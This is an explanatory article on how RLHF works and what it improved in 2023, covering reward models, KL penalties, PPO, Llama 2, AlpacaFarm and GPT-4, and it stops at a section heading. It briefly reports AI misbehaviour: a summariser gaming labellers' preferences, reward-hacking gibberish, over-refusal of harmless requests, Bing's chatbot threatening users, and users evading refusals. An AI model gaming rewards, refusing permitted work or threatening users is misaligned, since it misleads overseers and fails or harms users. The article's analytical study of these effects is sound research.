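# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023: what it improved and why it works

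## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. In rough outline, people read two answers that a language model wrote to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. In 2023 this became the standard last stage in building a chat assistant.

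RLHF starts with a base model, a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A base model continues any text it is given, including a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model made by Meta. Prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling act and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. All training after pretraining is called post-training. It includes RLHF, the imitation of example answers and, more recently, reinforcement learning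 on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

### From video games to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect reward, a number the designer normally defines with a formula. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer the goal from qualitative judgments, such as a preference between two behaviours. The name RLHF appeared roughly a decade later.

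Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds per choice. One network learned a reward function from these choices while another learned to maximise it. The contractors saw less than 1% of what the system did in training. About an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, which anyone can recognise even though it is hard to write a reward formula for it.

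Two years later OpenAI researchers applied the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage of fiction. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the source but skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They suspected that some labellers also checked for copying as a quick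 way to confirm accuracy. The model had learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, which was not what the researchers had wanted.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much of their effort into the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of this advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length accounted for about a third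 of the gap between feedback and imitation.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern for chat assistants. It extended the method from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's models, and named the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. The announcement, which Lambert quotes, said ChatGPT was trained using the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection.

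The InstructGPT recipe has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on better text. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 training prompts, some written by the contractors and some from customers.

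Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the data, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations outside the training set. That is normally the signal to stop, but they trained for 16 passes because further passes raised both human ratings and their reward model's scores. So even at this stage, raters could prefer a model that predicted the demonstrations less well.

The SFT model then generates most of the answers that people will compare. It also provides the starting weights for the reward model and the starting point for the last stage of training.

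### Reward modelling

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Engineers typically build one by replacing the SFT model's final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a layer that has one output. They train it on preference comparisons, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred.

People are asked to compare answers, even though the aim is a score, partly because consistent scores are hard to get. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. The 2022 Hugging Face guide *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* adds that different people's scores are not calibrated to one another. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer in a comparison only has to be better than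 the other, so a model can learn from a pair in which both are wrong.

The step from comparisons to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Christiano and colleagues compare the reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a rater prefers A.

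Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Because this leaves the zero point arbitrary, OpenAI set one by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

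For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs of answers per prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting and reduced computation. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy because they found that training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

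The Bradley-Terry model simplifies how people choose between answers. It implies that a rater almost never errs when one answer is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Raters also disagree with each other. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. In a test with the labellers split into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The second figure is close to the rate at which labellers agree with each other, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular people. Because labellers disagree, a reward model's score is an estimate of a noisy majority opinion.

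### Policy optimisation

The last stage treats the language model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, in this case answers to a prompt. The prompts need no human labels because the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this stage. The setup is simpler than most reinforcement learning because each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score.

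Training a model only to maximize its average score can make it collapse from a distribution over many answers to a single string. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if one answer has the highest score, the best policy always gives that answer, even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. With an imperfect reward model, that answer may not even be good; Hugging Face describes gibberish that still earns a high reward.

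The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, and q(y) for the reference model's probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the resulting objective in its usual form:

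maximise: expected reward − β × KL(p, q)

The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the model it started as. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style.

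This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale. The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out. Call the distribution above p-star. Solving the formula for r(y) and putting the result back into the objective turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p, p-star). The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals p-star.

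A small case shows how this behaves. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Dividing each product by that total gives the fourth column. Answer C has the highest reward, but B is the most probable because the reference model gave it three times the probability of C. Halving β squares the factors, which raises C's probability to two thirds.

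In the same example, the collapsed policy, which always answers C, scores worse than the reference model. At β = 1, the reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its net score is 0.5. The collapsed policy has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 10, about 2.3, for a net score of −0.3. The best policy has an average reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a net score of about 0.77.

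With this formula, an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward, and an answer with a chance of one in a million needs a reward about 13.8β higher to become as likely as one that the reference model gives almost every time. In theory, then, RLHF reweights the answers that the reference model could already give. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They also argue that the method works because it moves the model towards this target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. Their reasoning is that maximising reward without the penalty makes the model degenerate, while other ways of approaching such a target work well.

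Real training only approximates the formula, since computing Z directly would require listing every possible answer to a prompt. For one artificial task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. Their policy was still well short of that optimum after two million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap.

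### What PPO does

The algorithm that most groups used for this stage in 2023 was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model it repeats a short cycle:

1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete answer. The reference model computes how probable it would have found each token, which gives the KL penalty, and the program subtracts this from the reward.
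3. A further network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward was still to come. The difference between what came and what the value function expected is the advantage.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so.
5. After several rounds of adjustment on the same batch, the program discards the batch and the new policy writes a fresh one.

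"Proximal" refers to the limit PPO places on the adjustment in step 4. Repeated updates on one batch can change the policy a lot based on little evidence. PPO therefore divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and removes any further benefit once this ratio leaves a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If a useful token had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12 until the next batch. On simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates.

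Clipping limits how far the policy moves on any one batch, while the KL penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model, regardless of how many batches it took to move that far.

The procedure is computationally demanding because the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function all have to run during training, and the policy must keep generating text. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they found that training against the reward model made the policy worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, so they mixed in next-token prediction on pretraining text. This recovered most of the lost performance without lowering labellers' ratings.

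Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them. Answers from the model being trained, or from a close predecessor, are called on-policy data. Ziegler and colleagues found that new comparisons of on-policy answers helped with summaries but made no difference for the simpler style tasks.

### Using the reward model without reinforcement learning

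A reward model is useful even without PPO. Its simplest use is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the SFT model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. With the three answers in the table and N = 4, the user receives C if it appears at least once in the four draws, which happens 34% of the time. The user receives B 53% of the time and A 13%. The figure for C matches the exact optimum at β = 1. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering methods of this general kind as the sampling counterpart of KL-penalised training. The drawback is that every reply takes N times as much generation.

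Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does the extra computation once, during training. The developer generates many answers to each training prompt, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the model on them with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. Meta used this method for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model. PPO lowers the probability of answers that scored badly, whereas rejection sampling trains only on the high-scoring ones, a difference that is relevant to the disputes that followed. Lambert describes rejection sampling as among the most widely used and least documented techniques in the field, with no accepted explanation of why it works so well.

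### What nobody knew in 2023

By the start of 2023 the recipe was public, but it was unclear which part of it produced the benefit. The InstructGPT results could not settle this. Labellers had preferred a well-prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3, the SFT model to the prompted one, and the PPO model to the SFT model. But the step from SFT to PPO changed several things at once. It added judgments to what had been only demonstrations, trained the model on its own answers, added tens of thousands of prompts, penalised bad answers as well as rewarding good ones, and used a different learning algorithm. Any of these changes might have produced most of the improvement. Many companies doubted that they needed RLHF at all, and Lambert recalls the slogan of the time that instruction tuning (another name for SFT) was enough.

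In 2023 there were five explanations for why RLHF works. The first is that the model already gained its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and feedback makes it use the helpful ones reliably. The second is that raters can recognise a better answer than they could write, so comparisons can teach things that demonstrations cannot. The third is about honesty. People who write demonstrations can't tell what the model has learned, so only feedback on its own answers can train it not to go beyond that. The fourth is that the benefit comes from the comparisons rather than from reinforcement learning. This view gained support in May 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The fifth and least flattering is that raters like long, well-formatted and confident answers,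 and much of the measured gain came from giving them such answers.

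## What the method improved in 2023 and what it did not

All five explanations have to account for the same measurements, and few companies published many in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains test scores for the company's new flagship model, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training details. Meta disclosed more about Llama 2, a family of models it released in July with chat versions called Llama 2-Chat. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gave the year's most detailed public account of a full RLHF run.

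### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

Meta pretrained the base models, which ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning began with public collections of instructions and answers, but the researchers found many of these too uniform and too poor in quality to teach a model dialogue. Results improved when they set aside millions of these examples and used a much smaller number from their own contractors. They stopped collecting them at 27,540. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written. More demonstrations no longer seemed worth the effort, so Meta shifted its annotation work to comparisons.

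For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. The answers came from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness in the sampling, so that they would differ enough to give the annotator a real choice. The annotator also marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. InstructGPT's labellers had ranked several answers to each prompt, but Meta asked for a single choice, mainly to cover a wider range of prompts. Meta collected judgments of helpfulness and safety separately, because a thorough answer to a dangerous request is both helpful and unsafe.

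The collection reached 1,418,091 comparisons, averaging almost four turns of conversation each. In *Llama 2*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimated what it would cost at vendors' market rates. The estimate is rough, since the post gives $8 million or more in one passage and, after a correction, about $25 million in another. Few groups outside the largest companies could have paid either sum.

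Annotators delivered the comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta collected comparisons of the latest models' answers before each new round of tuning. As the policy improves, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly. The new comparisons kept that data close to the policy's current answers.

Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model had to learn to reward full answers to some prompts and refusals of others. Both started from versions of the chat model. The researchers wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the policy, since a reward model that knew less might favour invented facts. They also changed the loss to use the annotators' four-point ratings:

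loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m))))

The margin m is large when the annotator called the chosen answer significantly better and small when the two were close. Without a margin, a score difference of 0.8 in favour of the chosen answer gives a loss of 0.37. With a margin of 1, the same difference gives a loss of 0.80, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

The finished reward models predicted annotators' choices with the following accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Guessing would give 50%.

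| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | Safety model, safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

An overall accuracy of 63.2% can be enough for training because the errors are concentrated where the annotators themselves saw little difference, and a wrong choice between two nearly equal answers does little harm. Accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended. When Meta asked GPT-4 to pick the better answer, it was right 58.6% of the time on the helpfulness test and 58.1% on the safety test.

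During reinforcement learning, Meta used an answer's safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. On the safety test, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

Meta went through five rounds, numbered V1 to V5. It used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning through V4, then added PPO in the last round. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations at about 330 seconds each on the 70B model, so it took about 18 to 37 hours. Only the 70B model generated answers for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of those answers, so their results partly reflect imitation of a stronger model.

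Meta's third round of training used only samples from the second, and the resulting model was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

After a few turns, the early RLHF versions also stopped following standing instructions, such as a request to keep replies short or to play a public figure. The researchers fixed this with further fine-tuning rather than more comparisons. They attached an instruction to every user message in a set of conversations, sampled answers from the model, deleted the instruction from all messages except the first, and trained the model on the result. It then followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

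### What Llama 2-Chat gained

Meta compared each version of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using three kinds of judge. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round. Those results were biased, since Meta had trained the chat model to score well with these reward models. With GPT-4 as judge the lead was smaller, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time. The lead was smallest with human raters. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each, the 70B model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won 53%. The prompts were not the same for all three judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a win rate can depend heavily on who is judging.

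The human result is better described as a draw than a victory, because raters agreed with each other only moderately, and Touvron and colleagues found the least agreement in close contests such as this one. The margin over open models was wide, with the 34B version winning more than 75% of its comparisons with Vicuna and Falcon, two chat models of similar size.

The prompts also included no coding or reasoning tasks, which are among the hardest things people ask of an assistant, and raters judged only the last reply in long conversations. Lambert called Llama 2 the first open model he was convinced had reached ChatGPT's level, "except in coding". On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter base model scored 29.9%, while StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, scored 40.8%.

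Automatic tests showed larger changes. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, and Meta measured the share of answers that were both true and informative. That share rose from 50.18% to 64.14% for the 70B model and from 33.29% to 57.04% for the 7B model, so the smallest chat model scored higher than the largest base model. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about different groups, the share of toxic outputs from the 70B model fell from 24.60% to 0.01%.

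Both tests compare the base model with the finished chat model, so they measure the effect of all the fine-tuning, not just RLHF. Besides comparisons, the model had learned from safe demonstrations and from context distillation, in which it answers with a safety instruction in its prompt and then trains on those answers without the instruction. Some of the improvement probably came before any reinforcement learning. The researchers noticed early on that after seeing demonstrations, the model wrote safe replies that were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and they switched to RLHF after only a few thousand demonstrations.

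In a separate experiment, the researchers held about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data raised the average safety score and removed most of the worst answers, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. However, the model also refused more harmless requests. The researchers noticed this when they used the model, but the scores, which came from Meta's own reward models, did not reflect it. False refusals remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous without being so, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

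Touvron and colleagues gave RLHF much of the credit for Llama 2's writing, partly because, they argued, people are better at judging answers than writing them. Lambert thought they were the first to state in a paper that RLHF raises the limit on what a model can do, while other groups had presented it as a tool for style or safety. The published results can't confirm this claim because the Llama 2 team changed the data, the reward models and the training algorithm during training.

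### AlpacaFarm's comparison of methods

Two months before Llama 2, a group based mainly at Stanford had done this on a small scale. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta's previous generation, on 10,000 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and 16 crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, for a total of $3,000. Each training method started from the same model and used the same comparisons.

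Crowdworkers then compared each resulting model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model that had itself been through RLHF.

| Training of LLaMA 7B | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 6.5% |
| Supervised, 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| Supervised, 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| Supervised, then more of the same on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% |
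| Supervised, then fine-tuning on best-of-N answers | 45.7% |
| Supervised, with best-of-1,024 sampling | 50.7% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 55.1% |

The win rate rose by 48.6 points from the base model to the PPO model. Supervised fine-tuning produced 37.8 of those points, or 78%, and PPO added the other 10.8. Fine-tuning on five times as many demonstrations, by contrast, gave no improvement and possibly a slight loss. This may be because the demonstrations were Davinci003's own outputs, so a model that copied them perfectly would only have tied with it. Better demonstrations might have raised the win rate further.

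The comparisons helped only when used in certain ways. Training on the preferred answer in each pair made the model worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning. The two methods that clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N sampling and PPO, both used a reward model. Fine-tuning on best-of-N answers also used one, but its gain of 1.4 points is within the measurement error of about 1.7 points for each figure. Because of that error, PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-N sampling is less certain than its lead over supervised fine-tuning. DPO matched PPO at 46.8% when the raters were simulated, but Dubois and colleagues did not test DPO with human raters.

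The project's main purpose was to simulate human raters. The researchers prompted OpenAI's models to stand in for 13 annotators, at about a fiftieth of the cost of people, and reversed a quarter of their choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. The simulated raters ranked training methods in almost the same order as people did, but they were much less useful for training a model that people would like. When the researchers ran PPO on the noisy simulated choices, human judges gave the resulting model a win rate of 43%, no better than supervised fine-tuning alone. The win rate was 50% with consistent choices from a single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human choices. All three models were trained with PPO, so most of the difference must come from the feedback.

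Raters in the study preferred the 7B PPO model to Davinci003 55.1% of the time, and ChatGPT to Davinci003 52.9% of the time. This does not show that the PPO model is better than ChatGPT, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters and the raters liked longer ones. In a related automatic test without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

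The study covers one small base model and simple requests with no follow-up questions. It also could not determine whether the answers had become more accurate, better reasoned or merely better presented, because a win rate shows how often people preferred the answers but not why.

### GPT-4's exam scores

RLHF barely changed GPT-4's scores on exams, where each question has a right answer. OpenAI gave the model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

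Scores on individual exams changed by much more than the average did, rising on 13 exams and falling on 15. On AP Chemistry, a test for American high-school students, the score rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and on AP Microeconomics it fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of these tests are short, so the fall in microeconomics amounts to four questions out of 30, and a rise from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12 mathematics competition amounts to three out of 25. On the longest exam, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. Across six tests of mathematics and statistics, three scores rose and three fell. These results don't suggest that RLHF made the model better or worse at any whole subject.

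OpenAI began each prompt in this test with several sample questions, worked explanations and answers, which showed the base model what to do. Without them, a base model might continue an exam paper with more questions. OpenAI did not compare the two models on essays and other free responses, because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that followed instructions. So RLHF barely changed GPT-4's ability to answer these questions when the prompt demonstrated the format. Chatbot users do not normally supply solved examples first, and for them the difference between the two models would have been much greater than 0.3 points.

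RLHF did change other measurements in the report. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but after RLHF it scored far better. OpenAI did not check whether any of the test's questions were in the RLHF data. RLHF also made GPT-4's calibration worse.

The safety figures are harder to credit to human feedback. GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it produced toxic continuations 0.73% of the time on one test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But the two models differed in their base model as well as their later training, and OpenAI had added a second source of reward for GPT-4. After ordinary RLHF, the model still gave some harmful advice and refused some innocent requests, which OpenAI attributed partly to vague instructions to labellers. So it had GPT-4 classify each answer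 to a safety-related prompt against a written rubric, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive one or a harmful reply, and used the classification as the second reward during reinforcement learning. Users could still get around the refusals, and OpenAI also recommended monitoring for misuse.

### Mathematics, code and RLHF's later role

The measurements from 2023 support modest claims about RLHF. After the machine-learning conference ICML that July, Lambert wrote in the Interconnects post *Specifying objectives in RLHF* that the method was impressive at making chatbots "a bit better to use". He attributed this to removing bad behaviour and, to a smaller extent, adding capabilities. The reward only approximated what users wanted, because it came from labellers in a controlled setting.

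To make GPT-4 better at mathematics, OpenAI mixed the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks into the pretraining data instead of using human preferences. At the conference, several companies told Lambert off the record that many of their best applications depended on a different use of reinforcement learning, with reward functions designed for particular domains.

Large gains in mathematics and code came later, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model's score with a program's check of the answer or code. OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 made the approach widely known. A model can train this way for a very long time without learning to exploit raters' preferences, although it can still exploit a faulty test. Models in 2026 far exceed every score quoted here, and much of their progress in mathematics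 and programming comes from this training combined with better pretraining.

RLHF is still used in 2026, but as one part of a longer process. Developers usually combine supervised fine-tuning, some form of preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RLHF therefore no longer has to account for most of what a chat assistant can do, which is the role some people gave it when ChatGPT appeared. Preference training matters most where no program can check the answer, as with tone, clarity, level of detail and when to refuse. AI models now make many of the comparisons that people made in 2023, often following written principles.

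### How much of ChatGPT's success was RLHF?

The argument over that question began within two months of ChatGPT's release. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (25 January 2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some people concerned about AI safety thought that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so had sped up the development of dangerous systems. He replied that RLHF was not very important commercially at that point, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder techniques.

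Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, found this hard to believe. ChatGPT had just become very popular, and he thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF.

Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT: text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 (the Stanford study's Davinci003), trained with RLHF. In the side-by-side comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. He thought it mattered more to the public that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and had put it on a website anyone could use. The underlying model had also improved a good deal since GPT-3, which most people had not noticed.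 He expected that training ChatGPT with supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka said that last claim was their main disagreement. He thought demonstrations good enough to replace RLHF would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the model avoided. He also thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they said offensive or controversial things. Christiano answered that OpenAI already used demonstrations, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

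In February, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that soon became known for insulting and threatening users. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took the episode as evidence that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable. One commenter objected that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002, which also had no RLHF, did not. Another took a position between Habryka's and Christiano's, suggesting that RLHF is only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones.

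Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the dollar amount. Once Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion as the effect of ChatGPT. That did not settle how much of that effect was due to RLHF.

The Stanford results, published four months later, partly support both of them. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the rise in human preference, as Christiano would expect, but PPO added almost 11 points, a gain that more demonstrations of the same kind did not produce. Christiano's own example, text-davinci-002, also does not isolate the effect of demonstrations, because OpenAI had trained it partly on model outputs that labellers had rated highly. It had therefore learned from human judgments as well as human writing, though without reinforcement learning. Average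 win rates are nearly useless for testing Habryka's point about rare but damaging answers, since a model can win most comparisons and still occasionally produce a reply that makes the news. OpenAI never released a ChatGPT trained on demonstrations alone, so nobody has made the comparison that would settle the matter.

### Gains and limits in 2023

The table separates comparisons that isolate reinforcement learning from those that cover all fine-tuning.

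| Outcome | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improved reliably | Human preference, PPO compared with supervised fine-tuning alone | LLaMA 7B rose from 44.3% to 55.1% against Davinci003 |
| Improved reliably | Toxic output, all fine-tuning compared with the base model | Llama 2 70B fell from 24.60% to 0.01% |
| Improved reliably | TruthfulQA, all fine-tuning compared with the base model | Llama 2 70B rose from 50.18% to 64.14%; GPT-4 also improved greatly |
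| Mixed | Refusals | Fewer harmful answers, but more refusals of harmless requests, and users could still evade the safeguards |
| Mixed | Particular skills | Llama 2-Chat rhymed worse after its third round and recovered when Meta widened the pool of samples |
| Mixed | Knowing when it is right | GPT-4 gave more truthful answers but its calibration worsened |
| Did not change | Average score on 28 multiple-choice exams | GPT-4 scored 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after |
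| Did not change consistently | Mathematics and statistics exams | GPT-4's scores rose on three and fell on three |

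## The view that feedback brings out what pretraining taught

GPT-4 scored nearly the same on exams before and after RLHF, which is consistent with the view that a base model already has the knowledge and skills of a good assistant, and later training only makes it use them reliably. Pretraining text contains good answers to most kinds of question, along with bad answers, quarrels and advertisements, and a base model learns to continue all of it.

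The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* in May 2023. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the training that follows, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model might continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or a helpful reply, and alignment selects the helpful reply. If later training mostly teaches style, a small number of examples should be enough, and the researchers could test this prediction.

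### A thousand examples

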